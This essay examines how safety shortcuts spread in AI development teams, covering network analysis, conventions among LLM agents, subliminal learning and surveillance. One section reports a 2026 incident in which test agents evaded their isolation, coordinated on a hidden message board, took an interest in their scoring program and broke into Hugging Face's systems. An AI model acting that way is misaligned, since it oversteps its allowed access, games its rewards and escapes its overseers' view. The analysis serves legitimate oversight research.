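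People who resign or lose their jobs differ from those who stay. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 20% think its safety work is poor. If 5% of these critics leave and speak publicly, but only 0.1% of the other employees do, about 93% of the public accounts will be critical. If 60% of the staff think the safety work is poor, the share rises only to about 99%. A reader therefore learns very little about what most employees think from seeing that nearly all the public accounts are critical. The number of critical accounts would triple between the two cases, from 10 to 30, but that number also depends on how many journalists call and how freely people can talk.

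Barkett and colleagues suggest reading former staff's accounts together and treating agreement between independent accounts as evidence of normalization. It is hard to tell which accounts are independent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter together, Reuters' three sources on internal tools may be among its five sources on the staff warnings, and anyone who resigns now has probably read what earlier leavers wrote. Counting each account separately would repeat the mistake of the engineer who hears about one launch from three colleagues and treats their reports as independent.

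Current employees aren't neutral either, since they have salaries to protect and may no longer notice what a newcomer would find strange. Former employees aren't always hostile, as French-Owen's account shows. He helped launch a product, while Robinson oversaw reports on the risks of launches, so their different verdicts on OpenAI may partly reflect which colleagues each worked with.

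## AI agents as participants in a team's communication

Some of the communication within AI development teams now comes from coding agents. These agents write code and run tests, and some engineers ask them questions they would once have asked a colleague. A map of a team's communication that leaves the agents out may miss the source from which several people learned the same shortcut.

Suppose all nine members of the invented team that trains and evaluates models use the same agent, and the map includes it as a tenth node with a tie to each of them. No two people are then more than two ties apart. The agent's betweenness is 18.5, and the betweenness of E, who was the only link between the two groups, falls from 16 to 0.5. But these scores hold only if the agent can pass on to F what D told it. If it keeps no memory between conversations, it carries nothing between the groups, and E is still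 the only link.

Even an agent without memory can change how a shortcut spreads if it gives everybody the same advice. Suppose people adopt the short test suite only after two of their contacts have, and the agent recommends it to anyone who asks. If people count the agent as one of those two contacts, each of them needs only one colleague who has already adopted it. The complex contagion then behaves like a simple one, and a shortcut that A starts alone reaches all nine people in four steps. However, engineers may not give an agent's advice as much weight as a colleague's example.

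### Conventions among language models

Agents can also influence one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models would settle on a shared convention without being asked to. They used a naming game much like the one Centola's team had run with people.

A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the researchers' program paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see what had happened in their own last five games, but they weren't told that they belonged to a group.

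With three of the four models, groups settled on a single letter by about the 15th round. Groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a simpler version with two letters, Q and M, an agent almost always kept its letter after matching in its first game (99.4% of the time) and switched after failing to match (97.3%). A letter that gained a small lead by chance therefore won more matches, which increased its lead until the group settled on it.

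Both chance and the agents' own preferences influenced which letter won. Agents using Llama 3.1 showed no significant preference in their first game, choosing M 50.8% of the time, but by their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time. After one history of two failed games, they chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time, rather than the 85% expected if they treated the letters alike. A company that tests its agents one at a time, with no history, could miss a preference like this.

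Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues introduced a committed minority of agents that always chose the other one. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the established letter, compared with about 25% in Centola's experiment with people. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, so a single agent was enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. An AI company therefore can't assume that a few badly configured agents will have little effect on the rest, or that a few careful ones will be enough to restore a safety step.

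The game leaves out much of what matters in a software team. The agents met at random, and neither letter was safer or quicker than the other. Each agent remembered only its last five games, which may have made conventions easier to overturn. An agent wouldn't forget a testing policy in its standing instructions that way. The models are also older than those AI companies use now.

Teams may also mix models from different suppliers. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, found across seven model families that groups tended to adopt the largest model's opinion, even on a task with no correct answer. They attribute this to larger models being better at picking up patterns in their context, which leads these models to amplify the view already in the majority there. Two agents in identical network positions could therefore differ greatly in influence, and a centrality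 score based only on ties would not show this.

Agents also tend to give way to a unanimous group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites six studies in which models abandoned the answers they gave alone when their peers agreed on a different one. A peer that disagreed with the majority reduced this conformity, even if its answer was also wrong. So when agents review one another's code, one that objects to a skipped test might make the others more likely to object, even if it names the wrong test.

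### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

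It is hard to tell whether the messages changed what the agents did, because the agents may have behaved alike without them. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, makes friends resemble each other even when neither influences the other. The agents in the attack were also similar to begin with. About 95% were copies of the same model, working on the same kind of task. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, which gave them the same reason to look for a way around the rules.

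The agents probably didn't need anyone's example to start communicating. Some had set up a different board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI had wiped an even earlier board on 6 July by switching to a fresh server, and agents were leaving messages on the new server by 8 July. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. But the agent that started the main board seems to have overestimated how independently the others acted. It wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, when its own first message had prompted others to join in.

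The evidence for influence is better for specific practices. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set up its own because the main message list had become too long. It had apparently not seen the first mailbox, and in its written reasoning it described itself as introducing a new convention. Later, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox, noted the convention in its reasoning and made a similar one. Researchers rarely get such a clear record of copying among people, who don't usually write down where they got an idea.

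The timing of the attack also suggests that the agents influenced one another. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face and a second reproduced it and posted the result on the board, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Most of them would presumably not have known the method without the board. This shows that knowledge spread, but not that agents became more willing to attack because others were doing so.

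METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Each could have several reasons. Ninety-seven were interested in the program that scored their tasks, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers. So at least 54 gave neither social reason, although they could still have learned of the opportunity from the board. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail and warn that the agents they used for analysis were often unreliable.

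Some agents influenced others by assigning work, not only by example. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 48%) had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinator, directly or through others. But one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, so even copies of a model that read the same board don't always act alike.

METR's data lack a comparison group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis covers only those that used the board. The others could show how the same model behaves without messages, but the comparison would be imperfect because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help.

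An experiment could separate the two explanations. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) has two agents do a task independently, then tests how one influences the other in a second round. The first round shows what each would have done anyway. Suppose a model skips a check in 60% of runs on its own and in 70% after reading that a peer skipped it. The message then accounts for the ten-percentage-point increase, provided the rate doesn't also rise in a second round without a message.

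Copies of one model can influence one another when they start from different views. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) gave five otherwise identical agents different opinions and let them talk. It then fitted a variant of DeGroot's model, in which each agent keeps some attachment to its starting opinion, to their answers. The average weight on other agents' views was over 80%. If the weight were exactly 80% and each agent paid equal attention to all five current opinions, an agent that started at 0% among four that started at 10% would end at 6.4%, and the others would end at 8.4%. The instructions allowed agents to take their initial beliefs into account, so the weight may depend partly on the prompt.

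### What passes through training data

Agents can affect other models without sending them a message. AI companies sometimes train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can pass on traits that it never mentions.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only answers that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of these answers, without telling it about cats, and then ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

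Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. The add-on's size depends on a setting called rank. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The 50% fell to about 13% when the researchers removed the standard opening instructions that the model had seen in training.

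Other researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work by Feng, who found the effect at every LoRA rank after adjusting the training speed and the amount of data for each. It also cites two studies in which misaligned behaviour, not just a preference for an animal, passed to the student model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the effect as one of several kinds of "covert influence", in which neither a human reader nor an AI judge can find much sign of the trait in the training data.

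None of these experiments shows a habit of skipping safety tests passing between models in this way, and favourite animals are very different from engineering practice. But if it happened, a map of messages would not show the connection. An investigator could check whether the habit came from messages or training by starting a fresh copy of the model without access to earlier messages. If the copy still skipped the test, the habit would probably have come from its training. In the Hugging Face case, METR's remit didn't cover whether the model behind most of the attack might have influenced OpenAI's products by producing training data for them.

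### Trust in an AI teammate

The effect of an agent's habits also depends on whether people check its work, and colleagues influence that decision. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI about what happened when a human or AI teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI teammate. The interviewees' accounts suggested that these opinions spread more readily when the teammate expressing them seemed trustworthy.

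*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) measured behaviour as well as opinions. In both an online experiment and an observational study, a human teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted a person's own trust in it. This relationship disappeared when the person considered the teammate less trustworthy. In the observational study, the two people's trust may have been similar partly because they were judging the same AI's performance, but that wouldn't easily explain why the teammate's trustworthiness mattered.

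A respected engineer who stops approving an agent's steps one by one may lead others to do the same, but could also persuade a team to start checking again. Duan and colleagues also make it plausible that one agent could vouch for another, which is worrying if both run on the same model and overlook the same faults.

### Copies, memory and the limits of the comparison with staff

Agreement among three copies of a model is weaker evidence than agreement among three colleagues, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. All three miss it once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary from run to run and they may have read different things. An engineer who waits for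 two endorsements before dropping a test could get both from copies of one model and believe that two independent sources had confirmed the decision.

An engineer who moves to another team brings old habits along, but an agent may start its next task with no record of the last one. Notes can partly make up for this missing memory. On the Hugging Face board, a technical reset could wipe an agent's recent memory but leave its messages in place. The agent that founded the board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and more time left to run. A later wave of agents found the board and copied the first wave's system of signed messages.

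These agents introduced signatures after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. A company that maps its agents also has to decide what to count as a node. If 20 engineers each run ten copies of one model, a map with a node for every copy contains 200 agents and 20 people, and agents may fill the top of any ranking. A map with a single node for the model would show one very well-connected participant, but it would not show which copies had exchanged messages.

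When a person leaves a team, the next hire may work quite differently. If a company shuts down one copy of a model and starts another with the same instructions and notes, the replacement may well pick up the same shortcut its predecessor took. Changing the instructions instead could alter every copy's behaviour at once, without the need to persuade anyone.

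## How well measured networks match real influence

A map of a team's network records only who is in contact with whom, whether its nodes are people or copies of a model. A company that uses one to find the engineers whose habits others copy is assuming that the map includes the ties that matter, that the people at its centre influence their colleagues, and that others would change their habits if those people did. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, though usually one at a time and mostly in offices, hospitals, villages and schools.

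### Asking people whom they talk to

Researchers usually map a network by asking people whom they communicate with. From 1975, H. Russell Bernard and Peter Killworth, later joined by Lee Sailer, compared people's answers with records of their actual contacts. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviews seven of these experiments. In one, deaf people in the Washington area who messaged each other by teletype ranked the members of their group by how often they communicated with them. Twenty-five of them then logged their messages for three weeks. The person they contacted most was among the four people they had ranked highest only 52% of the time.

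The team also studied radio amateurs, a university department, an office and a fraternity. Across all seven experiments, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. The radio amateurs usually kept records of their contacts but were no more accurate than anyone else.

*Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V*, by Bernard, Killworth and Sailer, tested whether people report their communications more accurately when asked about recent periods. The study used an early computer conferencing system that logged every private message. Between December 1978 and April 1979, 57 volunteers each answered up to 37 computer-run interviews about periods that varied in length and in how recent they were. Accuracy was poor whatever the period, and the researchers found no way to predict which contacts a person would forget or wrongly name. They concluded that what people say about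 their communications "bears no resemblance to their behavior."

People's recall of their contacts is too inaccurate to give a good map of a network, but it is far better than guessing. In another teletype experiment, people picked their contacts of the past month from a list of 387 names and were right about half the time. At that rate, someone who had contacted ten people and picked ten names would get about five right, compared with an average of about 0.25 if they picked at random. Romney and Faust (1982), in *Predicting the Structure of a Communications Network from Recalled Data*, reanalysed one of the seven data sets with different methods and found that recall corresponded closely to observed behaviour.

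Freeman, who had sorted out the main centrality measures, then worked with Romney and Sue Freeman on errors in people's recall. Their 1987 paper, *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, compared attendance records from an academic seminar with participants' memories of who had been at a particular session. Participants tended to name regulars who had stayed away and forget occasional visitors who had come. Although they misremembered that session, their answers matched usual attendance fairly well.

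This makes surveys more useful for studying norms than Bernard and his colleagues feared, because people probably learn what is normal from colleagues they see all the time. Surveys are less useful for studying a shortcut that can spread in one conversation. An engineer who has lunch once with a friend from another team may well not name that friend in a survey six months later, even if the engineer still uses the setting the friend described.

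According to Brewer (2000), people forget a significant share of even their close contacts, and asking again or prompting them for more names improves recall slightly to moderately.

### Email against surveys

*Matter Over Mind?*, by Quintane and Kleinbaum, checked whether email logs, which don't depend on memory, show the same ties as a survey at a childcare agency in the New York area. Of the 31 staff in the agency's central office, 23 named up to ten people they worked with. The researchers compared these answers with three months of email, leaving out messages to more than four people and counting even one remaining email as a tie.

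The two maps had a correlation of 0.35, where 1 means they were identical and 0 means they overlapped no more than by chance. On average, people named 4.6 colleagues and emailed 7.3, which makes about 106 ties on the map of named colleagues and 168 on the email map. A correlation of 0.35 implies that about 69 ties were on both. So around 65% of the contacts people named also showed up in their email, but people named only about 41% of the colleagues they had emailed.

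Rank explained part of the difference. The agency had four levels of seniority, and people received about twice as many survey nominations for each step up, but no more email. One supervisor listed other supervisors and directors as the people he communicated with, and left out his own staff until an interviewer asked about them. Quintane and Kleinbaum conclude that people overstate their ties to senior colleagues and understate their ties to distant ones. Faulty memory is probably at least part of the explanation. Staff may also talk to directors in person, which email would miss, but the match was no better when the researchers counted only the contacts people said they emailed. At an AI company, a survey like this could make a senior manager look like the source of a habit that engineers had picked up from someone junior.

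Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, found closer agreement between reported ties and email at a consulting firm. All 31 managers in one office each chose up to nine contacts from a list of colleagues, and the researchers used six months of email to rank pairs of managers in three ways. The rankings placed a pair who had reported a tie above a pair who hadn't 87–89% of the time.

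To draw a map, though, one has to choose how much email counts as a tie. With its best cutoff, the most accurate method found 75.3% of the reported ties and wrongly added 12.2% of the other pairs. Thirty-one people form 465 pairs, but only about 75 of those pairs had a reported tie. The method would therefore find about 56 reported ties and add about 48 others, so almost half of the ties on the map would be ones no manager had reported. A looser cutoff from an earlier study found 97% of the reported ties, but nearly four in five ties on that map would have been unreported.

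Wuchty and Uzzi also found that email-based scores such as betweenness correlated significantly with the same scores from the survey. With 31 people, a correlation of about 0.36 is statistically significant, so this result alone doesn't show that the top broker in the email network would also be the top broker in the survey network.

Methods that match a survey equally well can still lead to different findings. *Methods for Inferring Health-Related Social Networks among Coworkers from Online Communication Patterns* compared three ways of building a network from email in a much larger data set. All three matched the survey about equally well, but they differed considerably in how well they predicted colleagues' body mass index. A researcher looking for similar testing habits among colleagues could likewise find them in one network and miss them in another.

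Software teams also record who changed which files, and researchers often draw a tie between developers who worked on the same files. To test whether such networks measure real collaboration, Meneely and Williams (2011), in *Socio-Technical Developer Networks*, surveyed 124 developers on three open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. They found that ties in the network were associated with the collaborators the developers named. Meneely (2011) adds, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, that central developers tended to be known as project experts.

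A reputation for expertise is a better measure of influence than email volume. But the best expert on a piece of code isn't necessarily the person whose example people follow when they decide whether to skip a test. Open-source developers also mostly collaborate online, which leaves a record. At a company where engineers share an office, the file history would probably miss more of their collaboration.

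### What one missing tie does to a ranking

Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the Robustness of Centrality Measures under Conditions of Imperfect Data*, used simulations to study how errors in network data affect centrality scores. They generated random networks, removed or added ties and people at random, and compared the scores before and after. Accuracy declined smoothly as errors increased, and the different measures were about equally vulnerable. This suggests that a company whose network map has a few random gaps will usually get a roughly correct ranking of people by centrality.

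A single missing tie can still ruin the ranking, depending on which tie it is. In the nine-person team, E is the only link between the training group (A, B, C and D) and the evaluation group (F, G, H and I). Suppose the map includes all of the team's 14 ties except the one between D and E.

| Measure | E's score on the full map | E's score without D–E | Ranked first without D–E |
|---|---|---|---|
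| Degree | 2 | 1 | F |
| Closeness | 0.57 | 0.57 | A, B, C, D and F |
| Betweenness | 16 | 0 | F |
| Eigenvector (top score = 1) | 0.63 | 0.32 | F |
| Constraint (low = broker) | 0.50 | 1.00 | F |

E has the lowest constraint in the team on the full map, which is the mark of a broker, but the highest on the faulty map. D's betweenness falls from 15 to 0. For closeness, the analyst can count only the people each person can still reach, and everyone except E now appears very close to those few people. E therefore drops from first place to last, even though E's score stays the same.

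Eigenvector centrality goes wrong in another way. In each round of the calculation, scores in E's half of the map grow by a factor of about 3.09 and scores in the training group by a factor of 3. The difference compounds until the training group scores zero, and an analyst might conclude that nobody who trains models has any influence. If A found a shortcut that people adopt after one contact, it would reach all nine people, not just the four predicted from the map.

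If the tie between A and B were lost instead, E would still rank first on betweenness with 16, and D's score would rise only from 15 to 15.5. If every tie were equally likely to go missing, there would be only a one-in-seven chance that a single lost tie was one of E's two.

But ties don't go missing at random. If Quintane and Kleinbaum are right that people understate their ties to distant colleagues, surveys will tend to miss the bridges between groups. If a survey missed 10% of ties within groups and 40% of ties between a group and someone outside it, it would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of E's ties. The simulations don't cover this situation, because both their networks and their errors were random.

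Measured networks can also leave people out. Quintane and Kleinbaum dropped the eight staff who didn't answer their survey. These eight were slightly more junior than the rest, and dropping them left 74% of the staff but only 54% of the possible pairs. If E didn't answer a survey of the nine-person team and the analyst dropped E, both bridging ties would disappear from the network.

An analyst can check for this problem by deleting or adding each doubtful tie and recalculating the ranking. If removing one tie drops E from first place to last, the ranking is too unreliable to base a decision about E on. Combining sources also helps. If email and a survey each independently miss 40% of bridging ties, only 16% will be missing from both. But the two could easily miss the same ties, such as those between people who only meet for an occasional lunch.

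### Whether central people hold power

Krackhardt (1990), in *Assessing the Political Landscape*, studied a firm of 36 people that sold, installed and maintained information systems. He asked employees whom they went to for advice and whom they thought everyone else went to. Colleagues gave higher power ratings to people who had a more accurate picture of the advice network, even after he controlled for those people's formal rank and centrality. An accurate picture of who was friends with whom was not linked to higher power ratings.

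In the nine-person team, D and F have the same score on every centrality measure. But suppose F knows that H and I usually follow G's advice, while D doesn't know whom A and B listen to. F can start by persuading G, so F may get a practice adopted more easily than D could. Centrality scores would miss this difference because they don't measure what F knows.

It is also possible that power gives people a better picture of the network, because colleagues tell powerful people more about what is going on. A study of one firm at one time can't separate the two explanations, and colleagues' ratings of someone's power don't show whose behaviour they copied.

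Kilduff and Krackhardt, in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations*, point out that how others perceive a person's ties also affects that person's power to act and their reputation. If engineers believe that a colleague has influence with the chief executive, they may assume that the colleague's shortcut was approved from above, even if the colleague and the chief executive have never exchanged a message.

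Many studies have used job rank as a benchmark because it is easy to look up. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) lists studies published between 2004 and 2020 that tried to recover rank from the Enron email archive, using the number of emails, centrality and other measures. *Social Centrality using Network Hierarchy and Community Structure* (2018) treats employees' position and pay as the ground truth for their social importance.

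Studies of Enron differ on how well network centrality matches rank. *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (2018) describes work in which eigenvector centrality had the strongest correlation with high status. In the same work, closeness was higher for top-ranked employees just before the investigation into the company, but higher for lower-ranked ones during it. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) found that the top ten on its centrality measures didn't reflect the management hierarchy. The only main executives to appear were the chairman, Kenneth Lay, who came fourth on betweenness, and the president, Greg Whalley, who came eighth on closeness.

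Neither result is much evidence about influence. A measure that recovered rank perfectly would only reproduce the company's organisation chart, and would miss an engineer with no title whose habits everybody copies. One that fails to recover rank might still identify that engineer, or it might only be detecting administrative work. As Quintane and Kleinbaum note, assistants exchange email with many people because their job is to coordinate them.

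The best position also depends on what someone is trying to change. Battilana and Casciaro (2012), in *Change Agents, Networks, and Institutions*, used surveys over time and eight case studies to examine 68 attempts to change how parts of Britain's National Health Service worked. Leaders whose contacts were mostly unconnected to one another, as a broker's are, were more likely to start changes that broke with established practice and to get them adopted. Such a network hindered changes that stayed close to existing practice.

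This seems to conflict with the models of complex contagion, in which a broker like E can't pass on a practice that people adopt only after seeing several others do so. But in those models people adopt a practice by watching their contacts, while the health service managers were campaigning. A broker can make a different case to each group, and contacts who don't know each other can't easily unite in opposition.

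If the finding holds in AI companies, E would be well placed to introduce a kind of evaluation the company has never used, while someone inside a close-knit group would be better placed to win support for a small addition to the existing tests. But the managers weren't randomly assigned to their networks, and ambitious managers may both build contacts in many departments and propose bolder changes. The managers also proposed their changes openly, which people who skip safety steps often don't do.

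### Whether acting through chosen people works

An experimenter can test influence more directly by changing what a few people do and watching everyone else. *Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2016) did this in 56 American schools with 24,191 students. The researchers mapped who spent time with whom in every school. They then chose some of the schools at random and, in each, invited a random group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict such as bullying. Those schools had 30% fewer disciplinary reports of student conflict over the school year than the others.

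Because the groups were chosen at random, some happened to include more of the students who attracted the most attention from others, and the programme had a larger effect in those schools. This is good evidence that it matters who takes part, but it doesn't prove that these students' ties were the reason. Popular students may also be more confident or persuasive, and might have had more effect than others from any position in the network. A company that only wants to know whom to ask for help can ignore this distinction, but it matters to a company that plans to give a quiet engineer more contacts, because the contacts alone may not make the engineer more influential.

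Finding influential people may not require a map of the network. The 2019 version of Banerjee and colleagues' study of gossip reports an experiment in 521 villages in Haryana, India. In some villages, the researchers told randomly selected people about monthly immunisation camps. In others, they told people whom villagers had nominated as good at spreading information. The number of children vaccinated each month was 22% higher in the villages where nominees received the news.

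People who can't list their own contacts can still pick out a good messenger. Bernard and colleagues had noticed something similar in their computer conferencing experiment, where people as a group knew some broad facts about the pattern of communication despite being wrong about their own. Combining many answers cancels out individual errors. Suppose 20 engineers each have a 30% chance of naming the best spreader out of 30 colleagues, and otherwise name one of the rest at random. The best spreader gets six votes on average, and everybody else gets about half a vote. Combining answers works only if the errors differ. If engineers all tend to name senior people, as the agency's staff did, more votes would make the mistake look more convincing without correcting it.

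The villagers were also spreading news of a service that was already available. Nominees could be very good at telling a company that a new safety test exists but still persuade few engineers to spend two days running it.

Health care provides evidence about professionals who know the recommended practice but don't always follow it. A 2019 Cochrane review of medical evidence by Flodgren and colleagues covered 24 randomised trials of local opinion leaders, people whose judgement their colleagues say they follow. The leaders promoted recommended practices among their colleagues, and compliance improved by a median of 10.8 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points.

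If an AI company's teams completed a required evaluation 60% of the time, the median improvement would raise that to about 71%. That gain would be worthwhile, but teams would still skip nearly three evaluations in ten. At the lower end of the middle range, compliance would rise only to 63.5%.

The reviewers often couldn't tell from the trial reports what the leaders had actually done. The trials also mostly compared opinion leaders with no intervention or with other methods, so they don't show whether an opinion leader does better than any willing colleague given the same training and time. The experiment in Haryana made that comparison, but among villagers.

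All three sets of experiments promoted something good, openly and with outside support, so they are better evidence about how to restore a safety step than about how engineers came to drop it.

### Mapping as surveillance

Krackhardt and Hanson (1993) wrote in *Informal Networks* that mapping employees' relationships could help managers "harness the real power in their organizations." Employees may reasonably not want managers to have that power. A map that shows who could spread a shortcut also shows who could organise a protest, who talks regularly to the safety team, and who was in touch with a colleague just before that colleague complained to the board. Removing the message text doesn't prevent this. Wuchty and Uzzi's data contained no text or subject lines, but they could still tell friends from other contacts fairly well by how quickly people replied to each other.

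Staff who accept that a company's security team may search these logs after a break-in haven't agreed to let managers use them to score their friendships. The company may already keep the logs for security and be able to map the network without collecting more information. But if a score can affect a promotion, the company is using the logs for something new and should expect staff to notice.

Staff who object can move their conversations to private apps. Private messages were already at issue when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. If D and E switched to a private app, the map would lose the tie between them, which would affect the rankings as described above.

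If staff move sensitive messages to private channels, the remaining data might still look almost complete. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 weekly messages are about skipped tests. After the company announces that it will map its communication network, staff move half of those 20 to private channels, along with 5% of the rest. The company still sees 94% of all messages, but only half of those it wanted to study. Neither Quintane and Kleinbaum nor Wuchty and Uzzi measured communication before and after staff learned of the mapping, so their comparisons don't show how large this effect is in practice.

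Mapping can therefore make a company less safe even if the company never punishes anyone. If an engineer is afraid to discuss a skipped test in the company chat, someone who remembers why the test exists can't correct them there. After an incident, investigators would find that the relevant messages were on personal phones or had disappeared.

Surveys have a similar weakness, because staff who know what a survey is for can leave out a friend they want to protect or name a manager they want to please.

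### Smaller maps and what they cost

A company can reduce these risks by reporting only group totals. In the nine-person team, management might learn that the training and evaluation groups have no direct ties and one go-between, or that three direct ties have appeared since the last survey. These totals can show that two groups have lost touch without ranking anyone.

Totals can hide the difference between a shortcut that spreads and one that stops. Suppose A and B start a shortcut that others adopt only after two of their contacts have. If the three new ties are C–F, D–F and D–G, all nine people adopt it. If they are A–G, B–H and C–I, evaluators G, H and I each have only one contact who uses the shortcut, and it never leaves the training group. A report of totals would show three new direct ties in both cases.

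Totals also fail to protect people in very small groups, because a total for a group containing only E describes E alone. Replacing names with numbers has the same problem, because anyone who knows the team would recognise the one person with a tie to each group.

It also matters who holds the names. The firm Wuchty and Uzzi studied designed the questionnaire, collected the answers and replaced the names with random numbers before giving the data to the researchers. This hid the managers' identities from the researchers, who had no power over them, but not from their employer. An AI company could instead let an outside researcher hold the names and give management only group totals. Staff would have to trust the researcher, and the company would have to accept that it couldn't check individual ties.

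Another option is to map only people who volunteer. Suppose each member of the nine-person team has a 70% chance of taking part. If the map includes a tie only when both people have agreed, it shows the whole path from D through E to F only when all three take part, which happens 34% of the time. If a report from either person is enough to include a tie, the chance rises to about 85%, but the map then includes people who refused. Refusals are also unlikely to be random, because someone who regularly skips evaluations has more reason to stay off the map than someone who never does.

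A company can answer some questions about influence without mapping its communication network. To find out whether a shortcut passes between colleagues, it could ask staff whether they had seen a colleague skip a certain step before they first skipped it themselves. People might not answer honestly, so each could privately toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody could then tell why a particular person had said yes, but the company could still estimate the true share, because about half of the staff would have said yes because of the coin. With 200 respondents and a true share of 30%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Reducing the margin to 6 points would take more than four times as many respondents.
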